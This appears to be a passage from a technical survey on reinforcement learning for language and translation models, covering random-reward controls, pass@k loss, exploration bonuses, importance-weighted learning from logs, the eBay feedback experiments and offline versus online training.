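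They then trained a German-to-English system that started at 30.31 BLEU. It reached 30.73 with a reward based on BLEU and 30.72 with a constant reward of 1. Subtracting a baseline, which should speed up learning, stopped the improvement. The constant reward carries no information about quality, so these results suggest the small gain came from sharper probabilities.

Choshen and colleagues also proved that minimum risk training does not maximise expected reward, because it rescales the probabilities within each sample. In their one-parameter example, expected reward is highest when the parameter is 0.25, but the method settles at about 0.295. This lowers expected reward only slightly, from 0.5625 to 0.5605.

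Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied that the experiment had left the system little to learn, since it trained on the same kind of text as before. They compared a system that had trained on TED talks and continued with the same talks to one that had trained on general translation data and had to adapt to the talks. The table gives BLEU scores, averaged over three runs for the trained systems.

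| Training | New domain | Same domain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.35 | 34.12 |
| Constant reward | 20.35 | 34.13 |
| BLEU reward | 22.62 | 34.24 |
| BLEU reward with average-reward baseline | 24.53 | 34.40 |
| Minimum risk training, 5 samples | 27.08 | 34.68 |
| Reference translations | 29.38 | not tested |

In the new domain, the constant reward made the translations worse at the usual learning rate and improved them by 0.09 points at a rate ten times smaller. Yet it sharpened the probabilities more than BLEU, the real reward, did. It raised the probability of the most likely token by 115 percent, compared with 89 percent for BLEU. Sharpening alone therefore can't explain gains of two to seven points.

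Their temperature tests are harder to interpret. In the new domain, the system scored 21.58 at a temperature of 1.2, 22.62 at 1 and 23.82 at 0.8, so it did better when it explored less. Kiegeland and Kreutzer attribute this to the system's unfamiliarity with the new text, which presumably made its less probable choices poor ones to learn from. But lower temperatures also produced sharper probabilities, so the peakiness effect could explain the result too.

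The reply shows clearly that the reward matters when a system adapts to new text. It doesn't explain why the constant reward gained 0.41 points in the original experiment but only 0.01 in the same-domain test. Rare outputs also remain a problem. Kiegeland and Kreutzer agree that all these methods would fail from a random start, because the system would never sample a translation that received any reward.

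### Random rewards for reasoning models

The same puzzle appeared in models trained on mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarises experiments in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. One explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, Qwen could complete the wording of 55 percent of the problems, compared with 4 percent for a Llama model.

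Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated problems too, so memory of the test can't be the whole explanation. They took two versions of an OLMo model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after some training on more selective data. They trained each version 16 times, giving both the same answers and the same random rewards. With answers written by the later version, the earlier model improved by 2.9 points on average and the later one by 13.7. The later model seems to have had an unused ability that almost any training could bring out.

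In a further test, they replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23 percent. Random rewards are not a practical training method, because identifying the best run requires checking its answers, but they are useful as a control. Before crediting an improvement to the reward, a developer should first measure how much the model improves with a reward that carries no information.

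### Losing answers the model used to find

If training reinforces the solutions a model already produces often, some rarer ones may disappear. Researchers check for this loss with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem in 30 percent of attempts and another in 5 percent, and training changes these figures to 90 percent and 0. Average single-attempt accuracy rises from 17.5 to 45 percent, but pass@64 falls from 98 to 50 percent because the model never solves the second problem.

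In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trained models did better than their starting models with one or a few attempts but worse with tens or hundreds. This held across several model families, algorithms and types of task. On one mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses did not explain the lead, since 24 of the 25 hard GSM8K problems that the starting model rarely solved had at least one solution with valid reasoning. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training makes a model more efficient at finding the solutions it already has but does not add new ones. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) points out that the gap narrowed but did not close when the trained model's temperature was raised until its choices were as varied as before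 training.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) makes the loss look smaller. It re-examined nine published models statistically, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, and only one showed adequate evidence, narrowly, of an early lead followed by a later loss. Limits on answer length had distorted the comparison. At 8,000 tokens, one starting model reached the limit in 31 percent of its answers and its trained version in 12 percent. With a limit of 32,000 tokens and 1,060 fresh problems, two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind, somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts, but two larger models did not.

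Where the loss was real, it came from 2 to 3 percent of the problems. For example, the starting model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On the problems it stopped solving, it had settled on a single wrong answer, often the starting model's most common answer. This form of the peakiness effect matters to users, but training raised the chance of success on most hard problems.

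The starting model does not always limit which problems the trained model can solve. In a controlled experiment in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning could solve some problems within 16 attempts that the starting model practically never solved in 1,024. Training the model to imitate its own successful answers worked faster at first but then levelled off.

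### Bonuses for trying something new

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, traced the loss of variety during training. The model's answers became less varied even on questions it had never solved, which give no update of their own. Because the parameters are shared across questions, as the model learned to settle on one answer for the questions it could solve, it did the same for the others. After enough training, it had solved fewer of the training questions than its starting model did with the same number of samples.

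Their remedy adapts UCB to the final answer, the only part of the output that is easy to count. A mathematics question has countless possible written solutions, but their models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average. If an answer has come up N times for a question, the method adds a bonus of 1/√N to its reward. This helped the model solve more training questions but did not reliably improve its test results, perhaps because it kept returning to answers that the verifier had already rejected. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive for an answer's first three appearances, zero at the fourth and negative after that.

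Song and colleagues also tried penalising answers that occur more than once in the same batch. A model could satisfy the counting method by giving the same rare answer eight times in one batch, whereas it could satisfy the batch penalty by giving the same eight different answers in every batch. The model solved more training questions with the counting method, but its answers after training were more varied with the batch penalty. On unsolved questions, eight attempts contained an average of 5.4 different answers with the penalty and 4.8 with ordinary GRPO.

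Their theory shows when counting answers helps. Suppose there are K possible written solutions, which are the arms, but only m different final answers. If learning about one solution has no effect on others with the same answer, regret can still grow in proportion to the smaller of K and the number of rounds T, which means no useful learning when K is enormous. If the learning does carry over, regret grows at most in proportion to √(mT log T), as in a bandit problem with m arms. The guarantee therefore depends on the network generalising across solutions that share an answer. The method does not work for translations or essays, because they have no short final answer to count.

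Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure novelty in a way that could apply to any text. While a model processes an answer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token. They average these lists into one vector h per answer and give each answer in a group the bonus

$$h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_j h_j h_j^\top$$

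where the sum runs over all the answers in the group, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The bonus is high when few other answers point in the same direction. For example, take λ = 1 and three answers with the vectors (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first two each get a bonus of 1/3 and the third gets 1/2.

A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, trained with this novelty bonus, solved as many AIME 2024 problems in 80 attempts as one trained with ordinary GRPO did in 256. It also kept up with its starting model at large numbers of attempts, while the ordinary GRPO model fell behind. But novelty is only a rough guide to quality. When Tuyls and colleagues used the same measure to pick varied answers from a large pool, the weakest models gained nothing or did worse. The measure also didn't help with answers sampled at a high temperature, which were often unusual because they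 were incoherent.

Another approach changes the training goal instead of adding a bonus. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, train a model directly for success within K attempts. An answer then gets credit only for improving on the best of the other K − 1. With K = 8 and a success rate of 0.5, a correct answer is the only correct one in the group 0.8 percent of the time, so training does little to concentrate the model further on that question. With a success rate of 0.01, a correct answer is the only one 93 percent of the time and gets nearly full credit. If all eight attempts fail, there is still no update. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) separates exploration from optimization completely by training some copies of the starting model to explore and then training another copy on what they find.

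### Can training extend what an agent can solve?

An agent that searches for information can use the result of one search to choose the next, so a small change in behaviour may lead to new solutions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions such as the nationality of a film's director, where the agent has to find the director's name before it can look up the nationality. The researchers trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 200 questions, and another on expert search records for the same questions. Each model then had 64 attempts at each of 100 new questions of this type, with up to five searches per attempt.

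The starting model solved 77 questions at least once, the model trained with GRPO solved 81, and the one trained on expert records solved 73. The GRPO model solved five questions that the starting model never solved, and failed on one that it did. In a single attempt, the GRPO model was slightly worse than the starting model, at 33.5 percent against 36.3, and it did better only as the number of attempts grew. Zhai and colleagues take this as evidence that reinforcement learning gives agents new abilities, in contrast to the results for mathematics.

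Five gains against one loss is weak evidence, though. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22 percent of the time. On mathematics problems without a search tool, which the training did not cover, the same comparison showed three gains and three losses. A question that the starting model solves once in a hundred attempts also has a 53 percent chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts, so the starting model may already have been able to solve some of the "new" questions. The comparison with expert records is more convincing. GRPO solved nine questions that the imitating model missed, while the imitating model solved only one that GRPO missed. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time. A version with an exploration bonus did less well than plain GRPO, with four gains and three losses.

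### Exploring on real users

A verifier can reject a thousand bad answers without harming any users. When the score comes from users, each experimental output goes to someone who needs a translation or help in a support chat. If one sample in a thousand is an improvement, about a thousand people receive experimental outputs for each improvement found, and many of those outputs will be worse than the usual one.

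Showing a new title once is also not enough to recognise an improvement. Suppose the usual title satisfies 60 percent of shoppers and a new one satisfies 65 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level, a website has to show each title to about 1,500 people. That is feasible for a popular product, but if only three customers will ever read a title, the system can learn only from patterns across many titles.

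Developers can do some of the exploring in private. Tuyls and colleagues suggest generating many candidates and sending only a varied selection for expensive checks. They tried this on protein designs, using prediction software instead of laboratory tests, and the average number of checks needed to find a plausible design fell from 240 to about 7. This saves work for paid annotators or a laboratory, but each shopper still sees only one title.

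Possible harm limits exploration more strictly than average loss does. A website can accept a slightly clumsy product title once in a hundred visits, but a mistranslated dose on a medicine label is unacceptable at any rate that exploration would need. The same is true of an agent that might delete a customer's files. A developer can let the agent explore freely in a copy of the customer's system, and restrict exploration with real customers to a few versions that have already passed safety checks. With so few versions, the developer can use epsilon-greedy, UCB or Thompson sampling to choose among them.

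## Learning from records of past outputs

A website can avoid much of this experimenting by learning from translations it has already shown. It stores each translation with its rating or click, trains a new version of the system on these records, and tests that version before release. Researchers call the records a log and the system that produced the translations the logging policy. A log is easy to collect, but it holds scores only for translations the old system produced, and the new system will produce different ones.

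### Why companies train on logs

Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* why updating a system directly from its users' reactions is risky. Some users give malicious or unrepresentative feedback, and an algorithm may misinterpret honest feedback. Either can make a live system worse before anyone notices. With a log, developers can first remove suspicious records and check what the system has learned. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* that learning during use would also slow down the service. Some companies now retrain on feedback from live users, but they still test each version before release.

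The terms "off-policy" and "offline" are easy to confuse. According to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), "off-policy" means that the model learns from outputs its current version did not produce, while "offline" usually means that it learns from a fixed dataset. A mathematics model that writes a batch of answers, takes eight training steps on them and then writes a new batch is learning online. But from the second step on, it is also learning off-policy, because the first step has changed the model.

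### Reweighting the old system's records

Suppose an old system showed title A on 80 percent of visits and title B on 20 percent, and a new system would show A on 30 percent and B on 70 percent. A earns a reward of 0.5 and B earns 1.0. The old system's log has ten visits, eight with A and two with B, so its average reward is 0.6. To estimate the new system's average reward from the same log, we multiply the reward in each record by an importance weight before averaging. The weight is the new system's probability of showing that title divided by the old system's.

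| Title | Records | Reward | Weight | Records × weight × reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 | 1.5 |
| B | 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 | 7.0 |

The total is 8.5, or 0.85 per visit. This is correct, since the new system would earn 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.85. The method works because the old system's probability, written μ, cancels out of the average:

$$\sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\, \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, r(x,y) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

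The same weights correct the policy gradient, so a developer can use them for training as well as testing. Statisticians also call the method inverse propensity scoring, where the propensity is the old system's probability of choosing the output.

The estimate is right on average, but ten visits contain exactly two Bs only 30 percent of the time. With one B the estimate is 0.52, and with three it is 1.18, which is above the maximum possible reward. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records gives 0.75 with one B and 0.90 with three. This normalised estimate is slightly biased, but it varies much less.

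Long texts make the problem worse, because the weight of a text is the product of the ratios for its tokens. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the problem by the effective sample size, the number of fresh samples that would give an equally good estimate. For n records it is n / (1 + v), where v is the variance of the weights. In the example the variance is 1.56, so ten records are equivalent to about four fresh samples. If a text consisted of ten independent choices like the one in the example, a million records would be equivalent to about 80.

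The same difficulty arises with agents that take many turns. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the log to train a model of the environment, then runs the new agent in it. This ranked agents better than the classic estimators did, though errors in the simulated environment can still build up from one step to the next.

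### When the old system always made the same choice

Now suppose the old system always showed A. All ten records then contain A, each with a weight of 0.3 / 1 = 0.3, and the estimate is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 instead of 0.85. The missing 0.7 should come from B, but the log has no record of B to reweight. If B's reward were 0, the log would be the same and 0.15 would be correct. Normalising the weights gives 0.5, which is A's reward.

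Commercial translation systems usually show only the most probable translation, because sampling would expose users to worse ones. In *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) note that, according to earlier theory, learning is impossible unless the logging system explores enough. They suggest that translation logs contain some exploration anyway, because the inputs vary. A system may translate the German word "Schloss" as "castle" in one sentence and "lock" in another, and the scores then show which choice suits which context. This variation can't help with a word that the logging system never used.

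With a log like this there are no useful old probabilities to divide by. The simplest objective multiplies each reward by the new system's probability of the logged output:

$$V = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\, p_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)$$

Here t numbers the records. Suppose a log has two records, a good translation of one sentence with a reward of 0.9 and a bad translation of another with a reward of 0.1. The new system gives each a probability of 0.5, so V is 0.25. Raising the bad translation's probability to 1 increases V to 0.275. Lawrence and colleagues prove that V is highest when every logged output with a positive reward has a probability of 1. In live training, the system would sometimes sample a better translation of the second sentence, and the higher reward would shift probability to it from the bad one. This can't happen with the log because it has only one translation of each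 sentence.

Lawrence and colleagues first repair this by dividing by the sum of the probabilities, so that the records compete with one another:

$$V_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\sum_t r_t\, p_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)}{\sum_t p_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)}$$

The new objective starts at 0.5. Raising the bad translation's probability to 1 lowers the objective to 0.37, and raising the good one's to 1 increases it to 0.63. But the objective reaches its maximum of 0.9 when every recorded output except the best has a probability of zero. If a third record had a reward of 0.8, training would push that good translation's probability towards zero too, and the lost probability could go to translations that nobody had scored.

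The second repair is a reward estimate, a model trained on the log to predict the reward of any translation:

$$V_{\text{est}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_t \Big[ (r_t - \hat r_t)\, \bar p_t + \sum_y \hat r(x_t, y)\, p_\theta(y \mid x_t) \Big]$$

Here r̂ is the estimated reward and p̄ the normalised probability. The second term gives a predicted reward to outputs that are not in the log, and the first uses the logged rewards to correct the prediction. In the example with two titles, suppose the model predicts, based on other products, a reward of 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B. The new system's estimated reward is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.78, which is much closer to 0.85 but now depends on the prediction for B.

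Lawrence and colleagues tested these objectives with simulated users, using sentence-level BLEU as the reward. The log consisted of the old system's single best translations.

| Training (BLEU on test data) | TED talks, German–English | News, French–English |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 22.76 | 25.27 |
| Normalised objective | 23.43 | 26.21 |
| With reward estimate | 24.17 | 26.32 |
| With reward estimate, its influence tuned | 24.78 | 26.40 |
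| Reference translations | 25.58 | 28.08 |

Sampling the logged translations instead gave a best gain of 2.09 points on TED talks, compared with 2.02 without sampling, so the lack of deliberate exploration made almost no difference. But these were statistical systems with only 12 or 14 adjustable weights, and every scored sentence gave information about all of them. A neural network with millions of parameters can change how it treats one sentence without learning much about others, so the result may not carry over.

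Predicting a new system's quality from a log was less successful. From 10,000 sampled translations, the researchers estimated the BLEU score of the system tuned on references. Average errors ranged from about 1 to 8 points, depending on the method and the data. Since the best gain from training was about 2 points, most estimates were too rough to use in deciding whether to release a new version. A developer would still want reference translations or human raters for the final test.

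A reward estimate is also least reliable for outputs unlike those in the log, and training tends to find outputs whose estimated reward is too high. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) trained chat models on about 45,000 logged exchanges, with rewards for signs of a good conversation. A standard method that learned the value of each next word produced a model that asked only questions, including "where did you say to me?" They got better results by penalising departures from a pretrained language model and using the lowest of several value estimates. The resulting model received higher ratings from 80 people than one trained with an existing offline method.

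### The eBay experiment

Real ratings were much harder to learn from than simulated ones. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) used logs from eBay, where Spanish-speaking shoppers saw machine translations of English product titles. A shopper who moved the mouse over a title saw the original and could rate the translation from one to five stars. The log contained 69,412 titles with about 148,000 ratings, and half of the titles had five stars.

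Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of these translations again. Their average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1). One translated title for bean seeds averaged 1 star from shoppers and 4.66 from the experts. The experts also disagreed with one another, so the task was hard even for them. Three more annotators, who only had to accept or reject the shoppers' ratings, accepted 42 percent, mostly high ones. A shopper's stars may have reflected the photo, the product or a late delivery.

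The researchers started with a neural system that had not been trained on product titles. They trained it on the star ratings with a version of Lawrence's normalised objective, computed over small batches because normalising over the whole log would take too much memory. Then they assigned the ratings to translations at random and trained it again.

| Training | BLEU on product titles |
|---|---|
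| Starting system | 28.38 |
| Stars as rewards | 28.19 |
| Random stars as rewards | 28.19 |
| Stars with reward estimate | 28.41 |
| Imitate all logged translations, likelihood only | 31.98 |
| Imitate all logged translations, mixed method | 34.47 |
| Imitate only five-star translations, mixed method | 34.35 |
| Imitate a random selection of the same size, mixed method | 34.16 |

Training on the real star ratings worked no better than training on random ones. Adding a reward estimate did not raise BLEU either. The number of edits needed to match the reference rose from 58 to 64 per 100 words, even though the system's estimated reward improved. The estimates correlated only weakly with the stars (0.12, compared with 0.88 when the same kind of model learned to predict simulated BLEU scores), and they were far too high for translations with serious faults.

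The large gains came from treating the logged translations as gold outputs. The mixed method combines likelihood training with minimum risk training, using BLEU against the logged translation as the reward. It gained 5.97 points with five-star translations and 5.78 with a random selection of the same size, a difference that was not statistically significant. So nearly all of the gain came from training on examples of translated product titles, whatever their ratings. The logged translations came from eBay's working system, which the new system was largely learning to copy, so the experiment doesn't show that eBay could have improved its own system this way.

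A second log came from searches on eBay. When a shopper typed a query in Spanish, eBay translated it into English to find products, then showed the product titles translated into Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a title, eBay stored it with the query. The researchers removed cases where the query translation or the search had probably gone wrong, which left 164,065 records. They rewarded the words in a translation that matched the query. For example, one shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock), but the title used "cerradura" for "lock", so only "bicicleta" matched.

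Query recall is the share of query words that appear in the translated title. This reward was combined with imitation because a system trained on query recall alone would have learned to write only the query words.

| | BLEU | Query recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 28.38 | 45.96 |
| Imitation of logged translations | 34.39 | 63.21 |
| Imitation with query reward | 34.52 | 68.12 |
| Logged translations themselves | not reported | 65.33 |

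BLEU rose by 6.14 points, of which imitation contributed 6.01 and the query reward 0.13. The reward had a larger effect on recall, adding 4.9 of the 22.2 points gained and raising the new system above the one that had produced the log. This is the study's best evidence that the system learned something from user behaviour that it could not have learned by imitation. But recall was also what the training rewarded, and the study did not test whether shoppers found products more easily.

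Noise is only one reason the queries helped and the star ratings did not. A star rating applies to one translation, but a query can score any translation of the same title, so the algorithm could sample five and compare them. The query also contains some of the right Spanish words, so it is partly a gold output and provides more than bandit feedback.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded in Reality*, used a similar idea to train a medical assistant on 1,600 logged conversations between pharmacists and patients. At each turn, a language model read the rest of the real conversation and listed what the pharmacist went on to find out. The assistant proposed a next question and earned a reward if the question targeted something on the list. It also had to judge when to stop asking, and it got no credit for a good question if it misjudged this. This method could score questions that no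 pharmacist had asked, but the log could not show how a patient would have answered them. Alibaba put a model trained this way into a live service and reports that the model did better than human experts in the company's own evaluation.

### Feedback hidden in chat logs

Users of chat models often give feedback in words, for example by repeating a request or pointing out a mistake. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that training on such feedback improved results on one benchmark but not on a harder one. When a strong model used the feedback to rewrite a weaker model's answer, the result was not necessarily better than what the strong model wrote from scratch. As at eBay, some of the apparent benefit of feedback came from copying a better system.

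Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) disagree, in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They had models revise faulty answers from real conversations with and without the user's feedback. A large model fixed the problem in 89 percent of cases with the feedback and 70 percent without it, and a small model fixed it in 53 percent with the feedback and 26 percent without it. Yet when only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, an AI judge that simply compared the two revisions preferred it 34 percent of the time for the large model and 54 percent for the small one.

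This is a good reason to doubt negative results that rest on AI judges. But the figures for real conversations are uncertain, because people agreed only weakly with the automatic check of whether a problem had been fixed. When the researchers planted the errors, agreement was high and the feedback still helped, by 9 points for the large model and 35 for the small one. They tested revisions of single answers, so the study doesn't show how much a model would learn from training on the feedback.

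### Imitating good records and suppressing bad ones

Selecting well-rated outputs and imitating them, as in the five-star experiment, is a common way to train language models. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, describe it as supervised fine-tuning weighted by reward, with a weight of 1 for the outputs that pass and 0 for the rest. It is closely related to importance weighting. For any positive ratio p/μ,

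$$\frac{p}{\mu} \ge 1 + \log \frac{p}{\mu}$$

If r is the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, r is always at least 1 + log r. When rewards are never negative, multiplying both sides by the reward and averaging over the recorded outputs shows that reward-weighted likelihood gives a lower bound on the new system's expected reward. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) calls this bound stable but loose. The two sides are 1.1 and 1.095 when an output has become 1.1 times as probable as before, and 3 and 2.1 when it has become three times as probable. Imitation is therefore a good substitute for maximising reward while the new system stays close to the old one, but becomes a poorer one as the new system moves away.

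Imitation ignores the failures in the log, which may be most of the entries on hard problems. A developer could give each failure a reward of −1 and apply the ordinary REINFORCE update, but this can ruin the model. The objective being maximized then includes −log p for each bad output, where p is the model's probability of producing it. This term rises from 2.3 to 6.9 as p falls from 0.1 to 0.001, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. In live training, the model stops producing the bad output and so stops being penalized for it, but a log presents the same output again on every pass.

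Le Roux and colleagues multiply the update for each bad output by its importance weight, capped at 1. If the output's probability was 0.1 in the old system and is now 0.001, the update shrinks to a hundredth. Good outputs keep their full weight, so the model can still learn quickly from ones it rarely writes. In tests on GSM8K with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, plain REINFORCE got much worse as the data became more outdated, and PPO stopped improving. DPO did better than both, and the new method did best.

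A baseline leaves the average update unchanged when samples are drawn from the current policy. Logged samples no longer follow that policy's probabilities, so the baseline terms don't cancel, and a positive baseline pushes the policy away from the old system's outputs in general.

DPO has a related weakness when its pairs of answers are fixed. Its objective depends on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. If the better answer falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the worse one from 0.2 to 0.02, the objective improves, although the better answer is now half as likely. The remaining 0.28 has gone to answers outside the pair that nobody has judged, as in Lawrence's normalised objective.

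### Offline and online training compared

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, provides the most direct evidence on how much fresh outputs matter. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, scored by a verifier, and on general requests, scored by a reward model. In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the answers before training began. In the online version, the current model wrote new answers at every step. Semi-online versions updated the model that wrote the answers only every 5, 10 or 100 steps.

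| Training | MATH-500 (%) | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge (%) | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| DPO, offline | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO, new answers from an updated model every 100 steps | 58.9 | not tested | not tested |
| DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| DPO, online | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO, online | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

Offline training achieved a little over half of the online gain in mathematics and between a quarter and a half of it on general requests. Since most rows use the same algorithm, the choice between DPO and GRPO can't explain this. More surprisingly, answers up to 100 steps old worked as well as fresh ones in mathematics, although a gap of 100 steps made training unstable on general requests. The online versions also had an advantage that a website would not have, because the verifier or reward model scored every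 new answer without affecting users.

Pairs written by a different model seem to be less useful still. In *CroCo* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model gained at most 1.7 points from preference pairs written by another model, and often nothing. Pairs from its own outputs brought improvements in 10 of 14 settings. *CroCo* attributes the gap to who wrote the answers rather than to their quality. But the other model had only 3 billion parameters, so quality may have played some part.

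Researchers have also measured how older samples affect online training. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) found that accuracy fell for all three algorithms tested when the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), by contrast, training on arithmetic puzzles stayed stable with 16 updates, even for a method without importance weights, though its developers expect the method to get worse with much older data.

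Two of the problems described above seem to be involved when training collapses. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) attributes one collapse, in training on answers ten steps old, to importance weights so uneven that a few answers dominated each update. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) finds that training collapses when it keeps suppressing the same low-scoring answers.

Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, avoid both problems by giving every stored answer a target probability. Their method adjusts the model until

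$$\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \approx r(x,y) - V(x), \qquad V(x) = \beta \log \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \exp\frac{r(x,y_i)}{\beta}$$

where k is the number of answers to the question and β controls how far the model may move. Take β = 1 and two answers, one correct with a reward of 1 and one wrong with 0. V is then 0.62, so the correct answer should become 1.46 times as probable and the wrong one 0.54 times. Once the wrong answer has reached its target, training stops pushing it down, however often it comes up again. There are no importance weights, so no single answer can dominate because of them.

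On three sets of competition mathematics problems, a model trained this way did better than one trained with GRPO. On coding, the method matched DeepCoder, a public model trained with a version of GRPO, while generating about a third as many answers, some of which were 400 updates old when the model learned from them. This shows that training can work well with quite old data, but the data still changed during training. The model that wrote the answers periodically received the new parameters, and the program then discarded the old answers.

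How old the data can be probably depends on the training method. In the experiment on shortening a model's reasoning, described earlier, *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* also renewed the stored answers periodically, but they still worked less well than fresh ones. That method only imitated correct answers, while DPO and the method of Ritter and colleagues also learn from failures and limit how far the model moves from a reference model. The tasks differed too, so this explanation needs a direct test. If the explanation is right, a company could collect a log, train on it offline, release the new version and start a new log, without updating the system after every rating.

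## Scores from users and from tasks

How useful a log is depends on the quality of its scores. The update rules assume the reward is already available, but a developer has to get it from a user's opinion, what the user does next, or a program that checks the result. These sources cost different amounts, and none measures exactly what the developer wants.

### Cost, noise and bias

| Source | Cost | Common error | What it measures |
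|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from one to five | A few seconds of someone's attention | People use the scale differently, or rate something else | An opinion of one output |
| Comparison | Reading two outputs | Similar outputs are hard to tell apart | Which output is better, not whether either is good |
| Heart or thumbs-up | Nothing extra, but few users bother | Friendly replies attract more of them | Approval at that moment |
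| Accepting a suggestion | Nothing extra | The user may delete it a minute later | Whether it looked useful |
| Unit test | Writing the test and running the program | It misses whatever it does not check | Whether the output passes |

When errors are random, training needs more ratings but still moves in the same direction on average. If a tired shopper is as likely to add a star as to drop one, the errors average to zero, and so does their effect on the policy gradient. This is why the translation systems of Nguyen and colleagues still improved with noisy simulated ratings.

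Systematic errors change the direction. Suppose users add a bonus b(y) to output y for something other than its quality, such as a cheerful tone. The average update is then

$$\nabla \mathbb{E}[r + b] = \nabla \mathbb{E}[r] + \nabla \mathbb{E}[b]$$

so training raises the bonus along with the quality, or at its expense. Collecting more ratings does not help, because they measure the same wrong total more precisely.

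### How well people agree

eBay's star ratings had proved useless for training, and one suspected reason was that shoppers rated carelessly. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, therefore collected ratings under better conditions. They took 400 pairs of English translations of sentences from German TED talks, with each pair coming from two different systems. Sixteen university students who knew both languages rated the 800 translations one at a time, on a scale from 1 to 5. In a second task, 14 participants compared the two translations in each pair. Nobody saw a reference translation, and some items came up twice, to show whether people agreed with themselves.

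The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{expected}}}$$

where D is the amount of disagreement, as observed and as expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. It was 0.23 for the ratings and 0.24 for the comparisons, so in both tasks people disagreed about three quarters as much as they would have by chance.

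The participants found comparing translations slightly easier than rating them, as researchers often assume. They were also more consistent with themselves when comparing (0.51 against 0.40), but with so few people that difference could be due to chance. Raters struggled to weigh different kinds of error against each other and to judge long sentences with one small but essential mistake. People comparing translations struggled with pairs that were similar or similarly bad.

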